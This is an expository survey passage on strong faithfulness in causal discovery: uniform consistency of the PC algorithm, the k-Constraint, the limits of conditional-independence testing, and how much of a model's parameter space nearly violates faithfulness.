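1. List every partial correlation among the observed variables. There are finitely many, and the equivalence class determines which of them must be zero.
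2. Test each one, and accept the class if every result matches the list.
3. If the class is correct, the test rejects it only when at least one of the separate tests is wrong. The probability of this is at most the sum of their error probabilities.
4. If the class is wrong, at least one partial correlation contradicts the list. Either it is zero where the list requires a dependence, or it exceeds λ where the list requires zero. Accepting the class would require a wrong result on that one, so the probability of acceptance is at most the largest of the separate error probabilities.

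For Gaussian variables, the usual partial correlation test can distinguish zero from any value above λ with uniformly small error, so the combined error also goes to zero uniformly.

With four variables there are 24 partial correlations, one for each of the six pairs and each of the four subsets of the other two variables. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each test uses a cut-off of 0.05, halfway between zero and λ. With 5,000 observations the cut-off is about 3.5 standard errors from both zero and λ, so each test errs with probability at most about 0.0004, and the chance of any error among the 24 is at most about 1%. An investigator who is willing to assume that λ is 0.1 can calculate this before collecting any data.

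The proof does not use the assumption that all common causes are measured, so Zhang and Spirtes extend the result to FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes. Estimates of the causal effects that the equivalence class determines are also uniformly consistent.

If λ is too large, some graphs have no distribution that satisfies the assumption. Zhang and Spirtes consider three independent variables A, B and C that all cause D. Because the causes are independent, their squared correlations with D are the shares of D's variance that they explain, and these shares add up to at most 1. The three correlations therefore cannot all exceed √3/3, or about 0.577. Likewise, d independent causes of a variable cannot all have correlations with it above 1/√d, so assuming a λ of 0.1 rules out any graph in which a variable has 100 independent causes. For any fixed set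 of variables, every graph on them has a λ-strong-faithful distribution if λ is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the number of variables.

### The k-Constraint

λ-strong-faithfulness excludes weak arrows, even though an investigator may not mind missing a tiny effect. Zhang and Spirtes therefore propose a more lenient assumption, the k-Constraint. For every pair a and b and every set C of other variables,

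|ρ(a, b | C)| ≥ k |μ(a, b)|,

where k is a small positive constant and μ(a, b) is the coefficient of the arrow between a and b when all variables have variance 1, or zero if they are not adjacent. Under faithfulness, a zero partial correlation implies that there is no direct effect. Under the k-Constraint, a small partial correlation also implies that the direct effect is small. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something similar when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients causally.

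For example, if Y = 0.05X + noise, the correlation is about as large as the coefficient, so this weak arrow satisfies the k-Constraint although it violates 0.1-strong-faithfulness. In the cancellation example, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is only about 2.6% of the standardised direct coefficient, so the k-Constraint rules out that example for any k above about 0.026. The later k-triangle-faithfulness assumption applies a similar requirement only to sets of three mutually adjacent variables.

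When weak arrows are allowed, the direction of even a strong arrow can be hard to infer. In the first four-variable graph, the direction of the strong arrow X₃ → X₄ can be inferred only from the relations of X₃ and X₄ with X₁ and X₂. If the arrows from X₁ and X₂ are weak, there is very little evidence about that direction.

Suppose α = β = 0.01 and γ = 0.6 in the first model. In the second model, let m = n = 0.007, and choose the other coefficients to reproduce the correlations with X₃. The correlations of X₁ and X₂ with X₄ are 0.006 in the first model and 0.007 in the second. Both models satisfy the k-Constraint with k = 0.1. For instance, in the second model the partial correlation of X₁ and X₄ given X₃ is about 0.00125, which is 18% of the coefficient 0.007. With 10,000 observations, the probability of any event still differs by less than 0.09 between the models, even though the effect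 of X₃ on X₄ is 0.6 in one and zero in the other.

Zhang and Spirtes generalise this in their first theorem. Under the k-Constraint, for any non-zero value of the effect of X₃ on X₄, no uniformly consistent test is guaranteed, as the sample grows, to accept that value whenever the first graph is true and the value is correct. By the total variation bound, a test with that guarantee would also accept the value when the second graph is true and the effect is zero. A uniformly consistent test must therefore sometimes return "no conclusion", even if background knowledge has reduced the possibilities to these two graphs and no distribution fits both.

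Zhang and Spirtes suggest modifying PC to return "no conclusion" unless the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ exceed fixed minimum values. This reintroduces part of λ-strong-faithfulness as a check on the data, so the algorithm requires weaker assumptions but reaches a conclusion less often. They had a proof that the modification works in the four-variable case but no general proof.

Hidden common causes make the k-Constraint less useful. If X₁ and X₄ might share an unmeasured cause, even the modified approach fails in the four-variable case. The constraint limits how small a partial correlation can be only when an arrow connects the two variables. A hidden common cause can make X₁ and X₄ dependent without an arrow between them, and this dependence can be too small to detect.

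### How large λ must be

In Zhang and Spirtes's theorem, λ stays fixed as the sample grows. Uhler and colleagues treat it instead as a threshold that can fall with n. For a fixed number of variables, they give the required threshold as

λ of order 1/√n,

the size of the sampling error in a correlation. Since a partial correlation of exactly 1/√n is only about one standard error from zero, a test will often miss it. For the probability of error to vanish, λ has to fall slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

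A higher threshold is necessary when there are many variables, because PC then runs many tests and has to get nearly all of them right. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that PC is consistent even when the number of variables p grows with the sample, provided that the graph is sparse. As Uhler and colleagues state it, their result requires strong faithfulness with

λ of order √(deg · log p / n),

where deg is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that PC conditions on at most deg variables at a time. It then chooses among roughly p^(deg+2) combinations of two variables and a conditioning set. The largest of N sampling errors is typically about √(2 ln N / n), and ln N is about (deg + 2) ln p.

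With 10,000 observations, 100 variables and a maximum degree of 4, the formula gives a threshold of √(4 × 4.605 / 10,000), or about 0.043, ignoring constants, compared with 1/√n = 0.01. Increasing the number of variables from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, which only raises the threshold to about 0.061. But lowering the threshold from 0.043 to 0.01 with 100 variables would take about 184,000 observations.

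### What PC needs

PC does not need every dependence in the graph to exceed λ, because it does not use all of them. Uhler and colleagues define a weaker condition, restricted λ-strong-faithfulness, which has two parts:

- **Adjacency:** any two adjacent variables have a partial correlation above λ in absolute value, for every conditioning set of at most deg variables.
- **Orientation:** any two non-adjacent variables with a common neighbour have a partial correlation above λ in absolute value, for every conditioning set that leaves them d-connected.

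PC needs the adjacency part to avoid deleting true edges and the orientation part to avoid misclassifying colliders. If λ is 0.05, the cancellation example violates the adjacency part, and the chain X → Y → Z with coefficients of 0.2 violates the orientation part. The longer chain W → X → Y → Z, with a correlation of 0.3 across each link, violates 0.05-strong-faithfulness but satisfies the restricted version. Its only dependence below 0.05 is between W and Z, which are not adjacent and have no common neighbour.

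According to Uhler and colleagues, the restricted condition is sufficient and "essentially necessary" for PC to be consistent. They say "essentially" because PC may not use every conditioning set that the definition covers, a difference they consider minor. The adjacency part alone is sufficient and essentially necessary for the consistency of conservative PC, a variant introduced by Ramsey and his co-authors that leaves a triple unoriented when the evidence about a collider conflicts. Under that condition, its arrows are correct, though it may leave some edges undirected that PC would have oriented.

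### Beyond Gaussian variables

Strong faithfulness gives a uniform guarantee only if there are uniformly reliable tests of the individual independencies. Gaussian variables have such tests because a single number, the partial correlation, measures their conditional dependence. Other variables can be strongly dependent even when all their partial correlations are zero, as the parity example showed, so an investigator has to test conditional independence directly.

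Shah and Peters (2020) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions if the conditioning variable is continuous. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland 2026) restates their theorem as follows. Suppose X, Y and Z have a joint density, and a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false-positive rate of at most α in large samples, uniformly over all conditionally independent distributions. Then the test's power in large samples is also at most α for every conditionally dependent distribution. The investigator could do just as well by ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random with probability α.

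A continuous variable can carry information in digits too small to measure. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, let Y equal X, and let Z be an unrelated number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. X and Y are completely dependent given Z. If we replace the twentieth binary digit of Z with X, the new Z is still uniformly distributed and differs from the old one by less than a millionth. But the new Z determines both X and Y, so they are conditionally independent given it, since once we know Z, learning X adds no information about Y. If the instrument records Z to only three decimal places, the two versions give almost identical data.

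Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*. They use the weak topology, in which distributions are close when they give similar averages for every bounded continuous function. If the space of values of Z has no isolated points, as with the real numbers, then the conditionally independent distributions are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any distribution. This is because we can approximate any distribution by one that puts all its probability on finitely many points (x, y, z). If two points have the same value of z, we can move one of them very slightly. Once all the z-values differ, Z determines X and Y, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

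The conditionally dependent distributions are dense as well. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues conclude that with measurements of finite precision, no test is even pointwise consistent for all distributions. The result depends on how one measures closeness. In total variation distance, a sequence of conditionally independent distributions cannot converge to a dependent one. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* uses this to prove that faithful distributions form an open set. But the two versions of Z in the coin example are far apart in total variation, because it takes into account events that depend on the twentieth digit.

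Sutherland shows that pointwise consistency is impossible even with exact measurements. Suppose a test's false-positive rate converges to at most α for each conditionally independent distribution separately. Then for every ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution that the test detects with probability at most α + ε in large samples. Two earlier papers claimed tests without this limitation, but their proofs contained errors.

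A test can be worth using even without uniform guarantees. Sutherland compares testing conditional independence with the t-test for whether a mean is zero. Among all distributions with finite variance, no test with a uniformly controlled false-positive rate has useful power, but the t-test is pointwise consistent and researchers use it constantly. Conditional independence is harder to test because it lacks even the pointwise guarantee.

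Sutherland constructs a test that controls the false-positive rate pointwise and detects, with probability tending to one, every dependence above a chosen threshold on a particular scale. If the threshold shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the test eventually detects every dependence. But if the variables have a joint density, the false-positive rate for some conditionally independent distribution then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one as the sample grows.

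Additional knowledge or assumptions can make the problem tractable. If Z is discrete, we can split the data by its values and test for ordinary independence within each group. If we know the distribution of X given Z, we can draw artificial values of X from it and compare them with the real ones. Otherwise, we can assume that the distribution of X or Y does not change too abruptly as Z changes. This rules out the coin example, where X switches between 0 and 1 whenever the twentieth digit of Z changes.

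Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues prove that a smoothness assumption of this kind, on X alone or Y alone, is enough for a consistent test with uniform control of false positives. But the assumption does not give uniform control of missed dependences. They also prove that at a fixed measuring precision, a uniformly consistent test can exist only if no distribution is a limit of both independent and dependent distributions. So even when all the distributions are smooth, an investigator who wants a uniform guarantee must assume that dependences do not come arbitrarily close to independence, as λ-strong-faithfulness does for Gaussian variables.

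## How much of the parameter space is nearly unfaithful?

λ-strong-faithfulness makes uniform guarantees possible, but an investigator needs some reason to believe that it holds. Uhler and colleagues worked out how often it holds when the strengths of the arrows are random. For many graphs it rarely does, even with only ten variables and a threshold of 0.01.

They use linear Gaussian models with noise of variance 1 and draw each coefficient independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The coefficients of a graph with |E| arrows are then a random point in an |E|-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. The probability that a draw violates λ-strong-faithfulness is the volume of the violating region divided by 2^|E|, the volume of the cube.

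### Six surfaces in a cube

For the complete graph on three variables, the exact violations lie on six surfaces in a cube, and on each surface one of the polynomials in the table below equals zero. For the conditional independencies, the table omits a factor that is never zero.

| Variables | Polynomial | Surface where it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | a₁₂ | plane |
| X₁ and X₃ given X₂ | a₁₃ | plane |
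| X₂ and X₃ given X₁ | a₂₃ | plane |
| X₁ and X₃ | a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ | saddle, degree 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ given X₃ | a₁₂ − a₁₃a₂₃ | saddle, degree 2 |
| X₂ and X₃ | a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₁₂²a₂₃ | curved sheet, degree 3 |

The degree is the largest number of coefficients multiplied together in one term. Each plane cuts the cube in half, and on it one arrow is missing. On the curved surfaces, all three arrows can be strong. For example, the saddle a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃ reaches the corner of the cube where a₁₂ and a₂₃ are 1 and a₁₃ is −1. All six surfaces pass through the centre of the cube, where there are no arrows.

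A near-violation occurs in a layer around one of these surfaces. The layer is the set of coefficients for which a given partial correlation is at most λ in absolute value. Lin, Uhler and colleagues (2012) call it a tube in *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*. The correlation of X₁ and X₂ is a₁₂/√(1 + a₁₂²), so with λ = 0.1 its tube is the slab where |a₁₂| is at most 0.1005, which fills about 10% of the cube.

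Integrating over the other coefficients in the same way shows that each of the six tubes fills between about 10% and 14% of the cube. Their volumes add up to about 67% of the cube, but the tubes overlap, so their union is smaller. The tubes around the three planes alone fill at least 27%. The probability that a random three-variable model violates 0.1-strong-faithfulness is therefore between 27% and about 67%.

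### Why independencies are polynomial equations

The polynomials come from paths in the graph. Each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the covariance of two variables is the sum of these products over all paths that run backwards along arrows to some variable and then forwards. Three such paths connect X₂ and X₃ in the complete graph:

- X₂ → X₃ contributes a₂₃.
- X₂ ← X₁ → X₃ contributes a₁₂a₁₃.
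- X₂ ← X₁ → X₂ → X₃ contributes a₁₂²a₂₃.

Their sum is the degree-3 polynomial in the table. When we condition on all the other variables, only a direct arrow and common effects contribute. This explains the polynomial a₁₂ − a₁₃a₂₃, whose second term comes from the collider X₁ → X₃ ← X₂.

The polynomial is more complicated when one conditions on only some of the other variables. Lin and colleagues describe it as a weighted sum over the paths that d-connect the two variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both cause X₃, which causes X₄. Conditioning on X₄ connects X₁ and X₂ by the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₃ ← X₂. The polynomial is then a₁₃a₂₃a₃₄², which has degree 4, and longer connections produce higher degrees.

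The partial correlation is the polynomial divided by the square root of a quantity that is always positive. It is therefore zero exactly where the polynomial is zero, and small only where the polynomial is small compared with that square root.

The number of polynomials also grows quickly with the number of variables. For p variables, there are p(p − 1)/2 × 2^(p−2) combinations of a pair and a conditioning set, which is 6 for three variables and 11,520 for ten. In a sparser graph, many of these combinations are d-separated, but a chain of ten variables still has 4,097 that are d-connected.

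### The general upper bound

For an arbitrary graph, Uhler and colleagues prove an upper bound on the violating share. The argument has four steps.

1. The violating region is the union of the tubes, so its volume is at most the sum of their volumes.
2. Let κ be the largest conditional variance that any variable can have for coefficients in the cube. Throughout a tube, the conditional covariance is then at most λκ in absolute value.
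3. The Łojasiewicz inequality converts a small value of a function into a short distance from its zeros. Within a bounded region, the distance from a point x to the nearest zero of f is at most c|f(x)|ᵏ, for some positive constants c and k. Every point of the tube therefore lies within c(λκ)ᵏ of the surface.
4. Crofton's formula limits the area of a surface inside a ball to a constant times the degree of its polynomial. Area multiplied by thickness then bounds the volume of the tube.

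Together these steps give

violating share ≤ C · 2^(−|E|/2) · c(κλ)ᵏ · (sum of the degrees of all the polynomials),

where C depends only on the number of arrows. The bound is larger for graphs with more surfaces, for surfaces of higher degree, which can bend more and so fit more area into the cube, and for thicker tubes.

Nobody can calculate it, however, because the Łojasiewicz inequality guarantees that c and k exist without giving their values. The exponent k strongly affects how thick the tubes are. If f(x) = x, then k is 1, and a value of 0.0001 means that x is within 0.0001 of the zero. If f(x) = x², then k is 1/2, and the same value means only that x is within 0.01. The tubes are much thicker around surfaces where the polynomial flattens out as x² does.

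Later work in geometry supplies part of what is missing. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (2012) gives a fully explicit bound on the volume within a given distance of a surface, in terms of the degrees. *Hausdorff approximations and volume of tubes of singular algebraic sets* (Basu and Lerario, 2021) proves similar bounds without assuming that the surface is smooth. Such results could replace the fourth step, but one would still need the unknown constants of the third step to get from a partial correlation to a distance.

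Showing that strong faithfulness is a restrictive assumption requires a lower bound, not an upper bound. Algebraic geometry gives no useful lower bound for graphs in general, because a polynomial's degree does not guarantee that its set of real zeros has any area. For example, x² + y² + 1 has degree 2 but no real zeros. Uhler and colleagues therefore study three families of graphs whose polynomials they can write down.

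### Lower bounds for three families

The families are:

- **Trees**, in which all arrows point away from a root and no variable has two parents.
- **Cycles**, in which the skeleton is a single closed loop. The arrows do not run all the way round, because the graph is acyclic.
- **Bipartite graphs K(2, p−2)**, in which X₁ causes each of p − 2 intermediate variables, and each of these causes Xₚ.

In all three cases the lower bound on the violating share has the form

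1 − (1 − λ)^N,

where N counts the surfaces. It is p − 1 for trees, p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 for cycles and (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1) for the bipartite graphs. With ten variables, the bounds are as follows.

| Graph | N | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Cycle | 46 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| K(2, 8) | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

The ten-variable cycle has only one more arrow than the tree, yet at λ = 0.01 its bound is four times as high.

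The bound for trees has a short proof, based on the formula for partial correlations that Lin and colleagues give. Take an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ and condition on all the other variables. There are no common effects in a tree, so the numerator of the partial correlation is just the coefficient aᵢⱼ. The denominator is

√[(1 + sᵢ)(1 + sⱼ)],

where sᵢ is the sum of the squared coefficients on the arrows leaving Xᵢ, and sⱼ is the same for Xⱼ. This is at least 1, so the partial correlation is at most |aᵢⱼ| in absolute value. A single coefficient between −λ and λ is therefore enough to violate λ-strong-faithfulness. The interval from −λ to λ has length 2λ and the full range has length 2, so each coefficient falls in it with probability λ. The p − 1 coefficients are independent, and they all escape it with probability (1 − λ)^(p−1). The violating share is at least the remainder, 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

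Conditioning only on the parent of Xᵢ, if it has one, gives a partial correlation of aᵢⱼ/√(1 + aᵢⱼ²), whose absolute value is also at most |aᵢⱼ|. The bound therefore also applies to the adjacency condition that PC needs to keep true edges.

The cases of cycles and bipartite graphs are less secure. Some of their surfaces are planes, one for each arrow, but the others are curved. In K(2, 2), which has four variables, X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₄ when

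a₁₂(1 + a₃₄²) = a₁₃a₂₄a₃₄.

The left side comes from the arrow X₁ → X₂, and the right side comes from the common effect X₄, which X₁ also influences through X₃. Larger bipartite graphs have one such surface for each combination of an intermediate variable and a nonempty set of other intermediates left out of the conditioning set. With ten variables, there are 8 × 127 = 1,016 curved surfaces in addition to the 16 planes.

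Uhler and colleagues show that each curved surface has at least as much area as a plane through the middle of the cube. They then apply the inclusion–exclusion formula from the tree case, which adds the volumes of the tubes and corrects for their overlaps. The formula is exact for the planes because each slab depends on a different coefficient and the coefficients are independent. The curved tubes share coefficients, so they may overlap more than the formula allows, which would make their union smaller. The proof does not measure these overlaps or show that the curved tubes are as thick as the flat ones. The extension to curved surfaces is therefore an analogy, and the figures for cycles and bipartite graphs depend on the simulations for support. The simulations do support them, since even the bound for bipartite graphs, which relies most on the analogy, lies very close to the simulated shares.

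A wider range of coefficients would lower these bounds. If the coefficients run from −r to r, λ/r replaces λ. For the ten-variable tree at λ = 0.01, doubling the range reduces the bound from 9% to about 4%. For K(2, 8) with noise of standard deviation 1, r would have to be about 200 to bring the bound down to 5%.

### Random graphs

Most graphs belong to none of the three families, so Uhler and colleagues also estimated the violating share by simulation. They generated random graphs with 3, 5 and 10 variables and between five and ten settings of the expected neighbourhood size (the average number of neighbours per variable). For each setting they drew 10,000 graphs with random coefficients, computed every partial correlation, and recorded whether the smallest non-zero one was below λ. They treated anything smaller than 10⁻¹² as zero to allow for rounding errors.

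A graph with ten variables and an expected neighbourhood size of 2 is sparse, with about ten of the 45 possible arrows. Yet the share of models with a near-violation was close to 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 in 80% of samples takes nearly eight million observations, so even with that much data, most of these models would have a near-violation. The share rose with the density of the graph, and also with the number of variables even when the neighbourhood size stayed the same.

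Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) compare the set of violations to a space-filling curve in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. A curve has no area, but it can come close to every point of a square if it winds densely enough. Similarly, few points in the cube are far from all the unfaithful surfaces.

The pattern also appears with categorical variables. *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) does the analogous calculation for them using hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two variables. For models whose parameters can vary independently, it gives the exact violating share instead of a bound.

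Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, ran a similar experiment with random nonlinear relations. They measured dependence by partial rank correlation and, for each data set, set λ to the threshold that best separated the d-connected cases from the d-separated ones. With six variables and an expected neighbourhood size of 1, only about half of the distributions were faithful at a threshold of 0.03, and 20% at 0.1. These shares are not directly comparable with those for linear models, because the best separating threshold allows some misclassified cases, while λ-strong-faithfulness allows none, and because rank correlation can miss some nonlinear dependences.

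The same experiment links a low λ to actual failures to recover the graph. Olko and colleagues took 90 data sets with five variables each, fitted neural networks for every possible set of parents and scored every possible graph, so neither a poor search nor a badly chosen model could explain the errors. The number of graphs they recovered rose from 6 with 80 observations to 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The data sets that needed 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05, whereas those that needed 20 had values around 0.2. Unlike PC, this procedure does not use independence tests to delete edges, so the difficulty is not limited to PC.

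### Weak arrows or cancellations?

A large violating share of the parameter space would matter less if it only reflected weak arrows. The lower bound for trees reflects only weak arrows, since it counts the cases in which at least one of p − 1 coefficients is close to zero. The same problem arises in ordinary regression, where finding out which variables affect Y requires every non-zero coefficient to exceed the detection threshold. Statisticians call this requirement a beta-min condition.

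Uhler and colleagues make this comparison themselves, but they give the violating share for a regression with s non-zero coefficients as 1 − (1 − 2λ)^s. A coefficient distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 falls within λ of zero with probability λ, not 2λ, so the share should be 1 − (1 − λ)^s. The corrected formula is identical to the bound for a tree with s arrows. With nine coefficients and λ = 0.01, both give 9%, whereas their formula gives 17%.

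To separate the effect of weak arrows from that of cancellations, Uhler and colleagues repeated their simulations with coefficients kept away from zero. They drew each coefficient's absolute value from between c and 1, with c equal to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

For trees, keeping the coefficients away from zero greatly reduced the share of parameter space that nearly violates faithfulness. Only one path connects any two variables in a tree, so effects along different paths cannot cancel, and a dependence can be small only if an arrow is weak or the path is long. If every coefficient in a ten-variable chain is at least 0.75 in absolute value, the correlation between the two ends is at least about 0.05.

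The reduction was smaller for cycles, and there was almost none for bipartite graphs. Strong arrows do not prevent cancellation when there are many paths. In K(2, 8), suppose the coefficient is 0.79 for the arrow from X₁ to X₂, 0.9 for the arrow from X₂ to X₁₀, and 1 for the other 14 arrows. Then X₁ and X₂ are almost exactly independent given X₁₀, because conditioning on their common effect creates a dependence that nearly cancels the direct effect. The cancellation would be exact if the first coefficient were 0.7875.

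In general random graphs with ten variables, keeping the coefficients away from zero made near-violations of faithfulness less common when the graph was sparse but made little difference when it was dense. An investigator who is confident that all the effects in a system are large can therefore rely on that only if the graph's skeleton has few closed loops, but she is still trying to infer that skeleton.

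### What remains if PC only has to keep the true edges

PC needs only the restricted condition, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations for only the adjacency part of that condition (adjacency-faithfulness), which leaves out non-adjacent pairs and large conditioning sets. For general graphs with ten variables, the share of the parameter space that violated the condition fell only slightly, and mainly for sparse graphs.

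For the cycle, the exponent N in the lower bound falls from p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 to 2p − 1, or from 46 to 19 with ten variables. This reduces the bound at λ = 0.01 from 37% to 17%. Adding the orientation part raises N to 3p − 2, or 28, and the bound to 25%.

For bipartite graphs the bound does not change. Each curved surface concerns an adjacent pair, X₁ and one of its effects. Since X₁ has p − 2 neighbours, the limit on the size of the conditioning sets does not exclude any of these surfaces either.

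Uhler and colleagues report, without showing the plots, that the shares for trees also stay similar. At λ = 0.01 this cannot be true of long chains. The correlation between the ends of a ten-variable chain is at most the product of nine coefficients in absolute value, and the product of nine uniform draws is below 0.01 about 95% of the time. So at least about 95% of draws violate full strong faithfulness, far above the lower bound of 9%. But the partial correlation between adjacent variables in a chain is always at least half the coefficient in absolute value, whatever the conditioning set. Adjacency-faithfulness therefore fails only if some coefficient is below 0.02 in absolute value, which happens in at most 17% of draws. Nearly all the violations in a chain are thus dependences between distant variables, most of which PC does not have to detect. Lin and colleagues also found fewer violations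 in stars, where no path has more than two arrows, than in chains.

The shares all depend on drawing the coefficients uniformly. The unfaithful surfaces all pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a distribution with more weight near that point would produce more near-violations, and one with more weight near the edges of the cube would produce fewer.

### How fast the number of variables can grow

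PC's threshold λ falls as the sample grows. It is of order √(deg · log p / n), where deg is the largest number of neighbours, p is the number of variables and n is the sample size. The lower bound 1 − (1 − λ)^N is approximately 1 − e^(−Nλ), which goes to zero only if Nλ does. The number of variables must therefore grow slowly enough relative to the sample size for λ to shrink faster than N grows.

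For a tree with a fixed maximum degree, N is about p, so p√(log p / n) must go to zero. This requires p to grow more slowly than √(n / log n). In a star, the centre is adjacent to every other variable, so deg grows with p and the limit is stricter. The table gives the limits that Uhler and colleagues derive and the value of each limit for 10,000 observations, ignoring constants.

| Graph and condition | p must grow more slowly than | Value at n = 10,000 |
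|---|---|---|
| Trees of bounded degree; cycles, restricted condition | (n / log n)^(1/2) | 33 |
| Stars | (n / log n)^(1/3) | 10 |
| Cycles, full strong faithfulness | (n / log n)^(1/4) | 6 |
| Bipartite graphs K(2, p−2) | log n | 9 |

The limits in the last column describe only rates of growth, so they are not cut-offs. If p exceeds them, a random model almost certainly violates the condition. Keeping p below them does not ensure that the condition holds, because they come from lower bounds on the share of models that violate it.

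PC's consistency in high dimensions was attractive because it seemed to allow more variables than observations. Uhler and colleagues conclude that this is unrealistic even for trees, unless the coefficients are distributed very differently from uniform. In the earlier example with 100 variables and 10,000 observations, at least 98% of trees violate strong faithfulness at the threshold of about 0.043. Reducing that lower bound to 5% would take about 69 million observations. In the bipartite graphs, each additional variable roughly doubles the number of surfaces. To compensate, λ has to halve, which requires a sample about four times as large.

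## Why does lowering the threshold help so little?

An investigator who collects more data can lower λ, which makes near-violations rarer. Zhang and Spirtes observe that for a fixed graph and any prior with a density, a small enough λ makes the probability of violating λ-strong-faithfulness as small as one likes. As λ falls, the tubes shrink toward the surfaces of exact violations, which have probability zero. But the probability can fall very slowly. In the sparse ten-variable graphs that Uhler and colleagues simulated, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001, which takes about a hundred times as much data, reduced the violating share only from about 0.9 to 0.7.

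Lin and colleagues derive the rate for a fixed graph. As λ goes to zero, the share of the parameter space inside a single tube behaves like

C · λ^ℓ · (−ln λ)^(m−1),

where C, ℓ and m are positive constants. The pair (ℓ, m), known as the real log canonical threshold, measures how singular the surface inside the tube is.

### Singular points make tubes thicker

The surface f = 0 is singular at a point where f and all its partial derivatives are zero. Typically the surface crosses itself there, or has no single tangent plane, as at the tip of a cone. Because f has no slope at such a point, it stays small farther from the surface, which makes the tube thicker there.

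Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters, x and y, each uniform between −1 and 1.

- **f = x.** The tube is a straight strip that fills a share λ of the square, or 1% when λ is 0.01.
- **f = xy.** This is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. If |x| is larger than λ, then y has to lie within λ/|x| of zero. Averaging over x gives a share of λ(1 − ln λ), or 5.6% when λ is 0.01. Two separate strips would fill only 2%.
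- **f = x²y³.** The share is 3λ^(1/3) − 2λ^(1/2), or 45% when λ is 0.01.

The pairs (ℓ, m) are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1/3, 1). The decline is slower when ℓ is smaller or, for equal ℓ, when m is larger. Every smooth surface has the pair (1, 1). When f is a product of powers of coefficients, ℓ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of coefficients with that exponent.

Replacing the uniform prior on the coefficients with any other smooth prior whose density is positive throughout the same region changes C but not ℓ or m, so the rate stays the same. For a whole graph, the tube that shrinks most slowly as the threshold falls sets the rate, because the volume of the violating region is at least that of the largest tube and at most the sum of the volumes of all the tubes.

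### A chain of ten variables

The decline can be slow. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → … → X₁₀, as before, the absolute correlation between the two ends is at most the absolute value of the product of the nine coefficients, so it is at most λ whenever that value is.

If a coefficient is uniform between −1 and 1, the negative logarithm of its absolute value has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The product is at most λ when nine such variables add up to at least −ln λ, which happens with probability

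λ · Σ (−ln λ)^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to 8.

This gives the earlier figure of about 95% at λ = 0.01 and still about 74% at λ = 0.001. The table compares the chain with shorter products and converts λ into a sample size n by setting λ = 1/√n, ignoring constants.

| Observations | λ | One coefficient at most λ | Product of two at most λ | Product of nine at most λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 99.9% |
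| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 5.6% | 95% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 74% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 19% |

Bringing the last column down to 5% would take more than three trillion observations.

The asymptotic formula is inaccurate at realistic sample sizes. For a ten-variable chain, Lin and colleagues find ℓ = 1, m = 9 and C = 1/8!, which gives the last term of the sum above. As λ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, that term rises from 5% to 13%, while the true share falls. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem and estimate the other terms by regression on a million simulated draws.

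An investigator also can't look up how small λ would have to be for her own system. Olko and colleagues found that sampling error and small true correlations made it infeasible to set a precise threshold between d-connected and d-separated pairs, even for simulated data where they knew the graph.

### What PC has to detect in a chain

Lin and colleagues interpret the share of parameters outside the violating region, with λ of order 1/√n, as the prior probability that PC recovers the true graph. For chains this is much too pessimistic, because PC needs only restricted strong-faithfulness, which in a chain concerns only pairs of variables one or two links apart. For variables two links apart, the smallest partial correlation PC may have to detect is between a third of the product of the two coefficients and the full product. If one coefficient is small enough to endanger its own edge, its product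 with a neighbouring coefficient is small too, so it is enough to calculate how often any of the eight such products in a ten-variable chain is small. By this calculation, between about 28% and 55% of ten-variable chains violate the restricted condition at λ = 0.01, and between about 5% and 12% at λ = 0.001. The hundredfold increase in data that lowers λ this much therefore helps PC considerably, although it hardly changes the share of chains that violate full strong faithfulness.

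### Stars and complete graphs

For any tree whose arrows point away from the root, m is the number of arrows on the longest path and ℓ is 1. In a star m is 2, so the violating share declines like λ(−ln λ), whereas in a chain of p variables it declines like λ(−ln λ)^(p−2). This explains why stars had fewer violations than chains in the simulations.

The constants have the opposite effect, however. C is 1/(p − 2)! for the chain and p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 for the star, which is 120 for ten variables. At λ = 0.01 the leading term for the star is about 5.5, but a share cannot exceed 1. The chain's leading term exceeds the star's only when λ is below about 0.0001, while in the simulations the chain is already worse at much larger thresholds.

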